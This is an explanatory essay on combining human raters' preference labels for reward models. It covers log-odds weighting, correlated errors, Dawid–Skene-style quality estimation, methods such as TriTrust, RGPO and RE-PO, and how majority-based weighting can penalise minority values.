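The log-odds sum also measures how confident to be. If all five raters agree, their answer is 98.6% likely to be right. If the 90% rater disagrees with the other four, that rater's answer is 53% likely to be right. A developer who records only the winning answer gives the reward model the same label in both cases. The developer could instead use these probabilities as training targets.

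### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that people who reason similarly and use similar evidence tend to give highly correlated judgements. Raters on one AI project also work from the same instructions and examples. If the developer screens applicants for agreement with its researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the raters' answers will probably be even more alike.

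Suppose nine questions in ten are ordinary, and each rater has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. The tenth rests on a popular misconception, and the chance falls to 20%. Each rater is then right 74% of the time overall. The table compares these raters with others who are equally accurate but make independent errors.

| Number of raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception |
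|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% |

Hiring more raters can't raise the figure above 90%, because the majority of a larger group is even more likely to be wrong about the misconception. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that a shared cause pulls the raters' accuracy below one half. If shared causes never pull it that low, the majority's error rate still approaches zero, but more slowly.

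The paper also gives a formula for how many independent raters a correlated group is worth. For $n$ raters whose votes have correlation $\gamma$, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

With a correlation of 0.1 between raters, the share of votes among a thousand raters fluctuates about as much as it would among ten independent raters. This alone doesn't give the probability that the majority is right.

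Calculating how much correlated errors limit a majority's accuracy requires a model of where the correlation comes from. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) divides the random variation behind each vote into a part that all voters share and a part unique to each voter. If the shared part is a fraction $\rho$ of the variance and each voter is right with probability $p$, a majority vote's error rate cannot fall below $\Phi(-\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho})$, however many voters there are. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters with 70% accuracy, this minimum is about 5% if $\rho$ is 0.1 and about 12% if it is 0.2.

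Correlated errors can make the log-odds rule less accurate than a head count. Suppose three experts, each with 80% accuracy, trained together so closely that they always give the same answer. Four other raters each have 65% accuracy and make independent errors. Log-odds weights that treat all seven as independent give the experts a total of 4.16 and the others 2.48, so the experts always win and the result is right 80% of the time. In a head count, the other four overrule the experts when all four disagree with them, and the result is right 82.4% of the time.

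In this example the head count is the best possible rule. The three experts are one source of evidence with a weight of 1.39, so only a unanimous vote of the other four should defeat them. For correlated voters in general, Shapley and Grofman recommend grouping them into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and giving each bloc a log-odds weight based on its accuracy as a whole. They expect this to work well even if the blocs are slightly correlated with each other.

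Errors can also be negatively correlated, which helps a group. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. The other two are independently right 90% of the time. Each voter's accuracy is therefore only 60%, but the majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three equally accurate independent voters. A unanimous vote must be wrong, so the best rule follows the majority when the vote is two to one and reverses it when all three agree, which no set of weights can do.

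Unanimity can also be a warning sign in less artificial cases. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* finds that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality if the voters' errors are more correlated on bad outputs than on good ones. For instance, raters who all like confident prose might approve the same confidently stated mistake.

### Weights from a few test questions

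So far we have assumed that the developer knows each rater's accuracy. In practice, the developer might estimate it by giving raters some test questions with known answers. Putting the observed score straight into the log-odds formula can go badly wrong if the test is short. A rater who is right 60% of the time has a 7.8% chance of answering all the questions correctly on a five-question test, which would give an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. With three such raters on the panel, there is a 22% chance that at least one gets a perfect score.

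Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, compare this plug-in rule with two alternatives. One uses the observed score minus one half as the weight, which keeps it finite but makes less use of a very accurate rater. The other is Bayesian. It starts from a prior belief about accuracy, described by two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and updates it with the test. A rater who gets $k$ of $m$ questions right receives the weight

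$$\ln\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}$$

Setting both numbers to 1 treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely in advance.

| Test score | Plug-in weight | Score minus one half | Bayesian weight, $\alpha=\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 5 of 5 | Infinite | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| 9 of 10 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 90 of 100 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 2.11 |

Berend and Kontorovich prove that if the prior is correct, no rule based on the same test scores can be right more often than the Bayesian one. They explain that without a prior, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

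The choice of prior matters most for raters with short records. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, someone who hasn't taken the test gets no weight. A developer who expects raters to be right about 70% of the time could choose $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=3$. Every untested rater would then start with the same weight, 0.85, so the rule would begin as a head count and move away from it as evidence came in.

Berend and Kontorovich also simulated panels of five experts. In one experiment, they chose accuracies for which the score-minus-one-half weights do especially badly compared with the best rule. Even so, the plug-in rule was the worst of the three on very short tests and took the lead only once each expert had answered about 13 questions. In another, they drew each expert's accuracy at random between 0% and 100%. The Bayesian rule did best throughout, and the plug-in rule needed about 60 answers per expert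 to overtake the score-minus-one-half rule. A head count was right only half the time, because the average expert was no better than a coin toss. It should do much better with raters who have passed a screening test.

Mathematical guarantees require far more data than the simulations suggest. Under Berend and Kontorovich's bound, a developer would need about 12,300 test questions per rater to be 95% sure that every plug-in weight for the panel of five is within 0.3 of its true value. The bound is conservative, but even 100 questions are too few to determine whether the 90% rater should be a dictator, because the standard error of that rater's score is three percentage points and the dictatorship depends on a difference of 1.3 points. A mistake would do little harm, since capping the rater's weight so that the other four could win when united would lower accuracy by only about 0.2 points.

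### Do estimated weights beat equal ones?

A plain average of several forecasts often does as well as a weighted average whose weights are estimated from past errors, even though the right weights would do better in theory. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Suppose two forecasters make independent, unbiased errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the combined forecast an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so even knowing the variances exactly lowers the combined error variance by only 4%. If the better forecaster's estimated weight falls below 0.5 or above 0.7, the result is worse than a plain average. When the weights are estimated from 20 past errors per forecaster, this happens about a third of the time, and on average the estimated weights do slightly worse than equal ones.

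Weighting can help more when people differ more in quality and the developer has many test questions. Li's experiments with AI judges come closer to these conditions. Li weighted as many as 174 judges based on the Bayesian formula above, measuring their accuracy on half of each benchmark's questions. Dropping the weaker judges could make the combined answer more accurate. But after a further step that corrected the panel's confidence, keeping all the judges generally gave better probabilities. Keeping only the top five raised the log loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, by between 19% and 123% on the four benchmarks.

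This is a reason to give weak judges a small weight instead of none, especially if the reward model will learn from probabilities. It helps less in choosing between estimated and equal weights, because both of Li's panels used estimated weights. The losses were also tiny, at most 0.019, so the panels were already assigning very high probabilities to the right answers. Human raters disagree far more often on the comparisons that developers need them for.

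*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct comparison, although it concerns opinions rather than right answers. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings. The researchers used answers from up to 20 of them to predict how the other 19 answered. They compared regularised averaging, which counts everyone equally and pulls the result towards a typical distribution, with a small neural network that learned to combine the answers.

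With yes-or-no answers, the network needed about 17 people to match what averaging achieved with 18, but with a five-point scale it needed only about ten. Kagrecha and colleagues explain that averaging uses only whether each answer falls above or below a given point on the scale, whereas the network can learn, for example, that a mildly negative answer from a harsh rater suggests others will be positive. Yes-or-no answers contain much less of this information, so the network gains less from learning about each person.

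These savings depend on having complete answers from a separate group to train the network. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate how many ratings a project would need with 10,000 questions and 20 raters per question, using a five-point scale and a measure closer to the one in reward modelling. Averaging would need 200,000 ratings. The network would need 140,000 plus 20,000 for training, which is 20% fewer overall.

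## Can raters' quality be estimated from their own labels?

Most of the comparisons that developers collect have no answer key, so developers can't check raters' answers directly. Several methods estimate accuracy from the labels alone. They rely on good raters agreeing with each other more often, because good raters tend to choose the right answer, while careless raters tend to make mistakes on different comparisons.

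### Scoring raters against one another

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. If the right answers were known, it would be easy to work out each rater's accuracy, and if the accuracies were known, it would be easy to work out the most probable answers. With neither known, the method guesses one, uses it to calculate the other, and repeats:

1. Give each item a provisional answer, such as the share of raters who chose each option.
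2. Score each rater by how often their labels match the provisional answers. An answer that is only 60% probable counts as 0.6 of a match.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For yes-or-no questions with both answers equally likely beforehand, step 3 can simply apply the log-odds rule to the estimated accuracies. The full method keeps a table of error rates for each rater. If $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $k$ when the true answer is $t$, and $\pi_t$ is how common answer $t$ is overall, then the probability that $t$ is the true answer to item $i$ is

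$$\gamma_{it}=\frac{\pi_t\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'}\pi_{t'}\prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_{ij}}}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the label from rater $j$. The product assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. No round ever makes the observed labels less probable under the model, so the procedure settles down, though not always on the best solution.

Estimating raters' quality from their own labels works well when bad raters are merely careless. If six raters are each right 90% of the time and a seventh clicks at random, the seventh matches the provisional answers inferred from the labels about half the time, so their estimated accuracy is about 50% and their weight is close to zero.

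Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, describe two later methods that can also detect raters who are consistently wrong. GLAD (2009) gives each rater an expertise score that can fall below zero. Crowd-BT (2013) ranks a fixed list of items from pairwise comparisons. It assumes that rater $k$ reports the choice predicted by the items' scores with probability $q_k$ and the opposite choice otherwise:

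$$P_k(i \succ j)=q_k\,\sigma(\Delta s)+(1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta s)$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the difference between the two items' scores. A $q_k$ near zero identifies a rater whose labels the method should reverse.

### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

Hosseini and colleagues bring this idea into reward modelling with a method called TriTrust-PBRL. It trains one reward model for everybody and, at the same time, a number $\alpha_k$ for each rater:

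$$P_k(y\succ y')=\sigma(\alpha_k\,\Delta R),\qquad \Delta R=R(y)-R(y')$$

The number $\alpha_k$ plays the same role as the factor $b_k$ in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. Suppose the reward model scores $y$ two points higher than the other response. A rater with $\alpha_k=1$ then picks $y$ 88% of the time, one with $\alpha_k=0$ picks it half the time, and one with $\alpha_k=-1$ picks it 12% of the time. Training therefore uses the first rater's labels as they are, ignores the second's and reverses the third's.

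Crowd-BT's formula suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button, while TriTrust's suits raters who struggle with close calls. A Crowd-BT rater with $q_k=0.8$ and a TriTrust rater with $\alpha_k=0.57$ both pick the better output about 64% of the time when the gap between outputs is one point. At four points, the TriTrust rater is right 91% of the time, but the Crowd-BT rater is right 79% of the time because one answer in five is still reversed.

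Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust with simulated raters on four simulated robot tasks: opening a door, sweeping an object into a target, running and walking. The first three tasks used four raters, three of them reliable and one who either reversed the true preference or answered at random. Each rater judged a separate set of comparisons, so the method could not take a majority vote on each comparison.

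With one reversed rater on the sweeping task, TriTrust reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for a system trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, an earlier method that weights all raters equally, stayed near zero. RIME, which looks for suspicious labels without tracking who gave them, levelled off at about half of TriTrust's success rate. On the running task, TriTrust scored about 800, compared with 570 for the best of the other methods that learned from raters. When the fourth rater answered at random instead, the gaps were smaller because every method could learn something from the other three.

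A consistently wrong rater can be more useful than a random one. On the walking task, a panel of two reliable and three random raters scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random rater with a consistently wrong one raised the score to 533. The same kind of swap helped in three of the four pairs of panels that the researchers could compare after 500 comparisons. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, when the random errors had averaged out.

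The researchers also trained a Dawid–Skene version, which kept the reward model but gave each rater an error rate like Crowd-BT's $q_k$. On the walking task, it levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust, and dropped to about 700 late in training. These tests show that the method can recover raters' types when they are as clear-cut as in the simulation. But few real people answer every question backwards, and a rater who disagrees with the others on one topic may agree with them on everything else.

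### The larger side decides what counts as quality

Changing the sign of every reward and every $\alpha_k$ leaves all the products $\alpha_k\Delta R$ the same, so the original and flipped versions predict every label equally well. No amount of data from these raters can show which version is true. Three raters could be reliable and one reversed, or those three could be reversed and the lone dissenter the only reliable judge.

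The training procedure chooses between them. TriTrust starts with all rewards at zero and all raters equally trusted, so at first every label pushes with the same strength. If three raters pull one way and one pulls the other, the reward model begins to lean towards the three. The method then adjusts trust by following the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k}=\sum\big[\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta R)-y\big]\Delta R$$

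where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose the first output and 0 otherwise. Training moves $\alpha_k$ in the opposite direction to this gradient, which raises it for raters whose choices match the reward model's lean and lowers it for raters who disagree. The dissenter's pull on the reward model weakens and eventually reverses, so the lean grows stronger and the dissenter looks worse still.

Hosseini and colleagues isolated this effect in a simpler simulation without robots, which they ran 200 times for each panel of raters. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the learned reward pointed the right way.

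| Panel | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

A reward model initialized with large random values already favors some responses over others before training on any labels. Raters who happen to agree with those initial preferences gain trust first, however few they are. Initializing at zero lets the majority set the direction, which is better only if the majority is right.

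The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It did little better than chance when there were equal numbers of each, and it learned the reversed reward when reversed raters were in the majority.

This is the reliable-majority condition. It can hold even when most of the panel isn't reliable, because raters who guess have little effect on the direction. For example, a panel of four reliable raters, one reversed rater and five who guess meets it. But if the reversed raters outnumber the reliable ones, collecting more labels from the same people doesn't fix the problem.

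Every rater in these simulations supplied the same number of labels. In an ordinary pooled dataset, the side with more labels would have more influence on the early estimates, even if it had fewer people. A few prolific raters could then set the standard for judging everyone else's quality.

### What language-model methods treat as true

Huang and colleagues' method, RGPO, applies the Dawid–Skene procedure to language models, with "tie" as a third possible label. It assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference. The researchers say they mean this only as a statistical way to combine conflicting labels, not as a single objectively correct answer. Even so, a rater's reliability score is the average probability that the rater's label matches the hidden preference.

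Huang and colleagues trained two small language models on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. They combined RGPO with three training methods, DPO, SimPO and IPO, and compared each combination with a version that counted all raters equally. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

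| Training method | Llama-3-8B, equal votes | Llama-3-8B, RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, equal votes | Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.55% | 38.30% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| SimPO | 60.45% | 63.29% | 73.09% | 80.05% |
| IPO | 42.04% | 42.94% | 54.56% | 55.82% |

Most of the gains are modest, and they don't all carry over to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder requests, where the Qwen model trained with DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

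The researchers also tested RGPO with parts removed. Counting votes equally but giving less weight to contested comparisons left the Llama model's DPO score at 35.77%, almost the same as before. Estimating reliability without that weighting raised it to 37.48%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the reliability estimates, but it's less clear that they help by finding better raters.

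RGPO also changes the training data by discarding any comparison it classifies as a tie. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% with equal votes to 29% with RGPO, so some of the improvement may come from removing contested examples. To check this, Huang and colleagues dropped comparisons on which raters had reported low confidence, which gave 36.08%. But raters who disagree can all be confident, so this removes different examples. A better check would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest head counts.

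Results on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, raise the same doubt. Its public version doesn't identify the raters, so the researchers treated each label's index within its comparison as if it identified a person. RGPO still improved most scores. They take this as evidence that the indices capture real differences in how people label, but it could also mean that much of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing who the good raters are. On MultiPref, which does identify raters, the lowest reliability scores mostly went to people who had labelled very few comparisons.

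Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model itself as evidence about whether a label is right. They assume that every comparison has a noise-free preference, the label that raters would give if they made no errors. Let $\eta_k$ be rater $k$'s estimated reliability and $p$ the probability that the current model assigns to the rater's choice. The probability that the label is correct is then

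$$w=\frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k+(1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

If a rater has a reliability of 0.8 and the model gives each choice a 50% chance, $w$ is 0.8. It rises to 0.97 if the model gives the rater's choice a 90% chance, and falls to 0.31 if the model gives it a 10% chance. In the last case, the training step puts 31% of the weight on the rater's choice and 69% on the opposite choice. The rater's new reliability is the average $w$ over all their labels.

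This approach can work with a single label per comparison, because the model's prediction takes the place of a second rater's label. But it judges raters less reliable when they disagree with the model, which was itself trained on the other raters' labels. Cao and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers each rater's true reliability if the model already matches the true preferences perfectly. That gives little assurance about earlier stages of training, when the model may have learned one group's preferences first.

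In experiments on two language models, RE-PO generally improved four training methods (the three above and CPO). The largest gain on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.0 percentage points over the standard version of the same method. That benchmark measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers, so it doesn't directly test whether RE-PO gave the right raters more weight.

In 2025, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan published a third method for language models, reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL). According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates how reliable each judgement is and uses the estimates to weight the training of the reward model. The same rater can therefore count for a lot on one comparison and little on another. The method still needs a standard of correctness, because a judgement can only be unreliable if it can be wrong.

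### Six raters against four

Suppose ten raters judge whether each of ten answers is acceptable. They all agree on six answers, but the other four contain jokes about religion, which six raters find acceptable and four do not. Everyone has read the answers carefully and reported their own view, so nobody has made a mistake.

A simple version of the Dawid–Skene procedure, with one accuracy per rater, starts from the vote shares. The agreed verdicts are 100% probable, and "acceptable" is 60% probable for each joke. Each of the six raters then gets a score of $(6+4\times0.6)/10=84\%$, and each of the four gets $(6+4\times0.4)/10=76\%$. The matching log-odds weights are 1.658 and 1.153. For each joke, the weighted votes now add up to

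$$6\times1.658-4\times1.153=5.34$$

in favour of "acceptable", which is a probability of 99.5%. The second round scores the raters against this near-certain answer.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy, each of the six | – | 84% | 99.8% |
| Estimated accuracy, each of the four | – | 76% | 60.2% |
| Weight, each of the six | 1 | 1.66 | 6.26 |
| Weight, each of the four | 1 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
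| The four raters' share of all the weight | 40% | 32% | 4% |
| Probability that a joke is "acceptable" | 60% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

After two rounds, the procedure estimates that the four minority raters are 60% accurate, only slightly better than guessing, and gives one member of the majority more weight than all four combined. The 60% is just the share of answers on which the two groups agree.

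A head count would also have declared the jokes acceptable, so the verdicts on these four answers haven't changed, but they now look much more certain. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 and a probability of 99.5% to a gap of 5.34, so the reward model would learn that almost everybody likes the jokes.

If the developer keeps the weights fixed, they also affect later questions, including ones that have nothing to do with religion. Suppose two of the other raters side with the four minority raters on a new answer. Those six would win a head count by six to four but lose the weighted vote by 25.0 to 14.2.

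More disagreement would make things worse. If the two groups had differed on seven answers out of ten, the second round would have estimated the minority's accuracy at about 31%. Their weight would be negative, so the procedure would count their votes for the opposite answer.

TriTrust would probably treat the original minority as noise. Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who gave reliable answers some of the time and reversed answers the rest. TriTrust gave this rater a trust value near zero or slightly above it. That makes sense if the rater is erratic, but the four raters in the example are completely consistent.

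### Telling values from errors

The labels do contain a clue that the four raters aren't careless. If four raters with 60% accuracy made mistakes independently, and one of them got exactly these four answers wrong, the chance that the other three would do the same is $(0.6^6\times0.4^4)^3$, or about one in 590 million. A developer who checks for this pattern can see that the independence assumption has failed and that the raters form two groups.

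Neither a single label nor the pattern can show why the raters differ. Those who disagree with the other six may share a value, share a mistake, or have recognized a slur that the six missed. To find out which, the developer needs information from outside the labels, such as the raters' reasons or their results on questions with known answers.

One reply is that expertise depends on the topic, so each rater should have a separate score for each topic. Hosseini and colleagues mention two similar projects, by Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), who used expertise functions specified in advance, and by Czempin and colleagues (2025), who learned a coefficient that varies with the situation. In the example, separate scores would preserve the minority's weight on the six agreed answers. On the jokes, though, the first round would give the minority an accuracy of 40% and a negative weight. Their objections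 would then count in favour of the jokes, raising the probability of "acceptable" to 98% in that round.

Czempin and colleagues avoid this reversal by not allowing negative expertise, so at worst their model ignores a rater. They also use trusted data to choose between versions of the model, so their method doesn't rely on the raters' labels alone. Topic scores make sense when some people know more about a subject than others, but when people want different things, topic scores concentrate the penalty on the subject where the minority disagrees with the majority.

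Another reply is to allow more than one reward function. With two, one could fit the six raters perfectly and the other the four, so nobody would have to be inaccurate. Hosseini and colleagues cite PrefMoE (2026), which learns several reward functions and blends them according to the behaviour it is evaluating. It doesn't tie each function to identifiable people, so a developer would still have to find out whose preferences each one represents. Crowd-PrefRL (2024) can identify minority viewpoints, but in its tests every user labelled every comparison, which would be expensive for a large language model.

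Using separate reward functions avoids mistaking disagreement for error, but it doesn't determine how the model should behave when the functions conflict. Since neither group is wrong, the developer can't use accuracy to decide whether to weight the functions 60–40, give the two groups equal influence or let users choose between them.

### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also use quality estimates before any labels exist, to choose which rater judges the next comparison. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) models each rater with a known rationality parameter $\beta$, which works like a positive $\alpha_k$. The method calculates how much each rater's answer is expected to improve the current reward estimate, and selects the rater with the largest expected improvement.

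A less rational rater is often more helpful than the most rational one. Suppose the developer wants to know whether output A is one point better than output B or two. A rater with $\beta=10$ picks A almost every time either way. A rater with $\beta=1$ picks A 73% of the time if the gap is one point and 88% if it is two, so the developer can estimate the gap from how often this rater mistakenly picks B.

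Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated raters who compared restaurants. Their method learned the reward more accurately than always querying the most rational rater or choosing one at random. It tended to query highly rational raters first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less rational ones later, to learn by how much. A fixed weight for a rater's quality therefore doesn't measure how useful that rater is for the next question.

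Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also consider the cost and timing of asking raters. At each step, their system either acts on what it has learned or pays to ask a rater. In a simulated task of recommending academic conferences, the version that chose its raters earned more reward than a version assigned raters at random, which usually failed to identify the best conference.

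Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a rater's rationality. If a rater picks the worse of two items a fraction $P$ of the time, the estimate is $\ln(1/P-1)$. This is the log-odds weight for an accuracy of $1-P$, up to a scale factor shared by everyone who judges that pair.

To use this formula, the developer has to know which item is worse. Both papers on choosing raters assume that everybody shares the same underlying preferences, and Barnett and colleagues leave raters with different reward functions to future work. In the six-against-four case, both groups would get similar estimates from a pair of answers on which everyone agrees, but not from a pair that divides them. If the developer takes the majority's favourite as the better item and a minority rater picks the other one 90% of the time, that rater's estimate is −2.2, outside the range the model allows.

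Freedman and colleagues warn that such estimates could track seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the system would ask some groups too rarely and miss their views. They suggest auditing the estimates for bias and adding fairness constraints to how the system distributes questions. Without a guaranteed share of questions, an underrated group would have few chances to correct its score, because the system learns only about the people it asks.

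## Can tests, consistency or peers identify better judgement?

Estimating rater quality from the labels alone favours the majority when raters disagree about values. To avoid this, a developer can use other evidence, such as test results, qualifications, whether raters give the same answer twice, or what other people think of their judgement. Each relies on its own standard of good judgement, which somebody has to set.

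| Source of the score | What it measures | Whose standard it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Test with an answer key | Agreement with the key | Whoever wrote the key |
| Qualification | Training or experience in a field | The profession |
| Repeated or reworded questions | Agreement with one's own earlier answers | Whoever decides which questions are equivalent |
| A chair's opinion of each rater | Often, agreement with the chair | The chair |
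| Votes on which value is wiser | Whether other people see a gain in wisdom | The participants, and whoever writes the comparisons |
| Support from opposed groups | Agreement among people who usually disagree | The groups, and whoever defines them |

### Screening by agreement or qualification

Screening, which gives each rater a weight of one or zero, can make a panel less accurate. The earlier panel had five raters with accuracies of 90%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%, and a head count of their answers is right 81.6% of the time. A pass mark of 65% leaves two raters, who disagree on 34% of questions. If the developer breaks ties at random, the pair is right 80% of the time. A pass mark of 80% leaves only the best rater, which raises accuracy to 90% but lets one person decide every question.

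OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices in 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT team screened raters using a 75% cut-off for agreement with its researchers, but it isn't clear that this made the raters more alike. A second group, which the team recruited from the same suppliers without a screening test, agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters.

Anthropic's researchers screened crowdworkers for quality by spot-checking their writing rather than filtering by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They mostly let workers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

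Agreement with a researcher differs from accuracy even when a question has a right answer. Suppose the researcher is right with probability $q$, the rater is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If the researcher is always right, a rater needs 75% accuracy to reach 75% agreement. If the researcher is right 90% of the time, the rater needs 81%, and if the researcher is right 80% of the time, the rater needs 92%. If the researcher is right 70% of the time, even a perfect rater would agree only 70% of the time, so only raters who share some of the researcher's mistakes could expect to reach 75%.

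On questions about values, the same cut-off selects people who share the researchers' values. Coyne links the extension model to tests that compare raters' answers with the designers' own. To use raters as evidence about facts, a developer needs an answer key that doesn't depend on the designers' opinions, such as records of what later happened to patients.

Choosing experts by qualification replaces the designers' standard with a profession's. For *HealthBench* (2025), a test of how well language models answer health questions, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. They wrote criteria for judging answers in 5,000 conversations and assigned points to each criterion. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. A developer could also use criteria like these as a training reward.

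The points also determine how much a clear explanation or a sympathetic tone matters compared with a correct dose. As with the two drugs, medical expertise doesn't settle that.

### Letting a chair weight the reviewers

Instead of using a test, the developer could appoint a senior person to decide how much each rater should count. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) study this arrangement in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, with academic conferences in mind, where senior researchers assess the reviewers of each paper. In their model, a non-voting chair estimates each reviewer's accuracy and turns the estimate into a log-odds weight.

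The chair has no answer key either. The model therefore assumes that the chair's estimate of a reviewer's accuracy equals the probability that the two of them agree, which is the $A$ in the formula above. If the chair's accuracy is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon_j$ and the reviewer's is $\tfrac12+\varepsilon_e$, the formula becomes

$$A = \tfrac12 + 2\,\varepsilon_j\,\varepsilon_e$$

A chair who is right more than half the time therefore ranks all the reviewers correctly. The chair also gives positive weights to reviewers who are better than chance and negative weights to those who are worse.

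Abramowitz and colleagues apply this to the same panel of five. A chair who is right 60% of the time gives the 90% reviewer a weight of 0.32, the 70% reviewer 0.16 and the others 0.08 each. The true log-odds weights would let the 90% reviewer decide every case, but under the chair's weights the other four can outvote that reviewer if they all agree. With the chair's weights, the panel is right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under the best rule. The chair would need an accuracy above 96.2% to reproduce the best rule.

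A mediocre chair does well here because the weights only need to be in roughly the right ratios. The chair's weights are close to 1, 2 and 4, the same ratios as the reviewers' accuracies minus one half. But if the chair is right only 40% of the time, every weight keeps its size but changes sign, and the panel is right only 10.2% of the time.

The result also depends on the chair and the reviewers making independent errors. If one reviewer always gave the same answer as the chair, their perfect agreement would earn them an infinite weight, and the panel's accuracy would fall to the chair's 60%. A developer who trains raters on the chair's worked examples risks a milder version of this problem.

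Making a reviewer the chair also removes a vote from the panel. In one set of simulations, each person's accuracy was equally likely to fall anywhere between about 50% and 100%. Five reviewers with equal votes were right 89.7% of the time. Making one of them the chair raised this to 91.3%, and adding a sixth person as chair instead raised it to 93.6%.

Adding more chairs made no noticeable difference. This may be because imperfect chairs in this model all underestimate how much better than chance good reviewers are. Averaging several chairs does not cancel out this error.

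A chair is riskier when some people are usually wrong. When the researchers drew accuracies evenly from ranges that extended below 50%, turning one panel member into a chair made the result less accurate in almost all cases. When they drew accuracies from bell-shaped distributions, a chair tended to help unless average accuracy was about 80% or higher, when a head count of everyone did better.

These results all concern questions with a right answer. If the chair and a reviewer disagree about how much risk a patient should accept, the weight the chair gives the reviewer measures how closely the reviewer shares the chair's values.

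### Do raters agree with themselves?

A developer can also ask raters the same question twice and give more weight to those who repeat their answers. This avoids comparing raters with researchers or with each other. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues, argues for checks of this kind on the grounds that some labels don't express a preference at all. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related.

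Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets. In PRISM, people score language models' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

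| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Some of the gaps are hard to explain as considered opinions. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request reworded.

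The overall rates are less certain. A robustness check in the paper uses the same similarity cut-off for PRISM but counts 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. That is close to the median rater's 56.4% but far above 19.9%. The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of these pairs differed in how harmful they were, so careful raters might well score them differently. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases.

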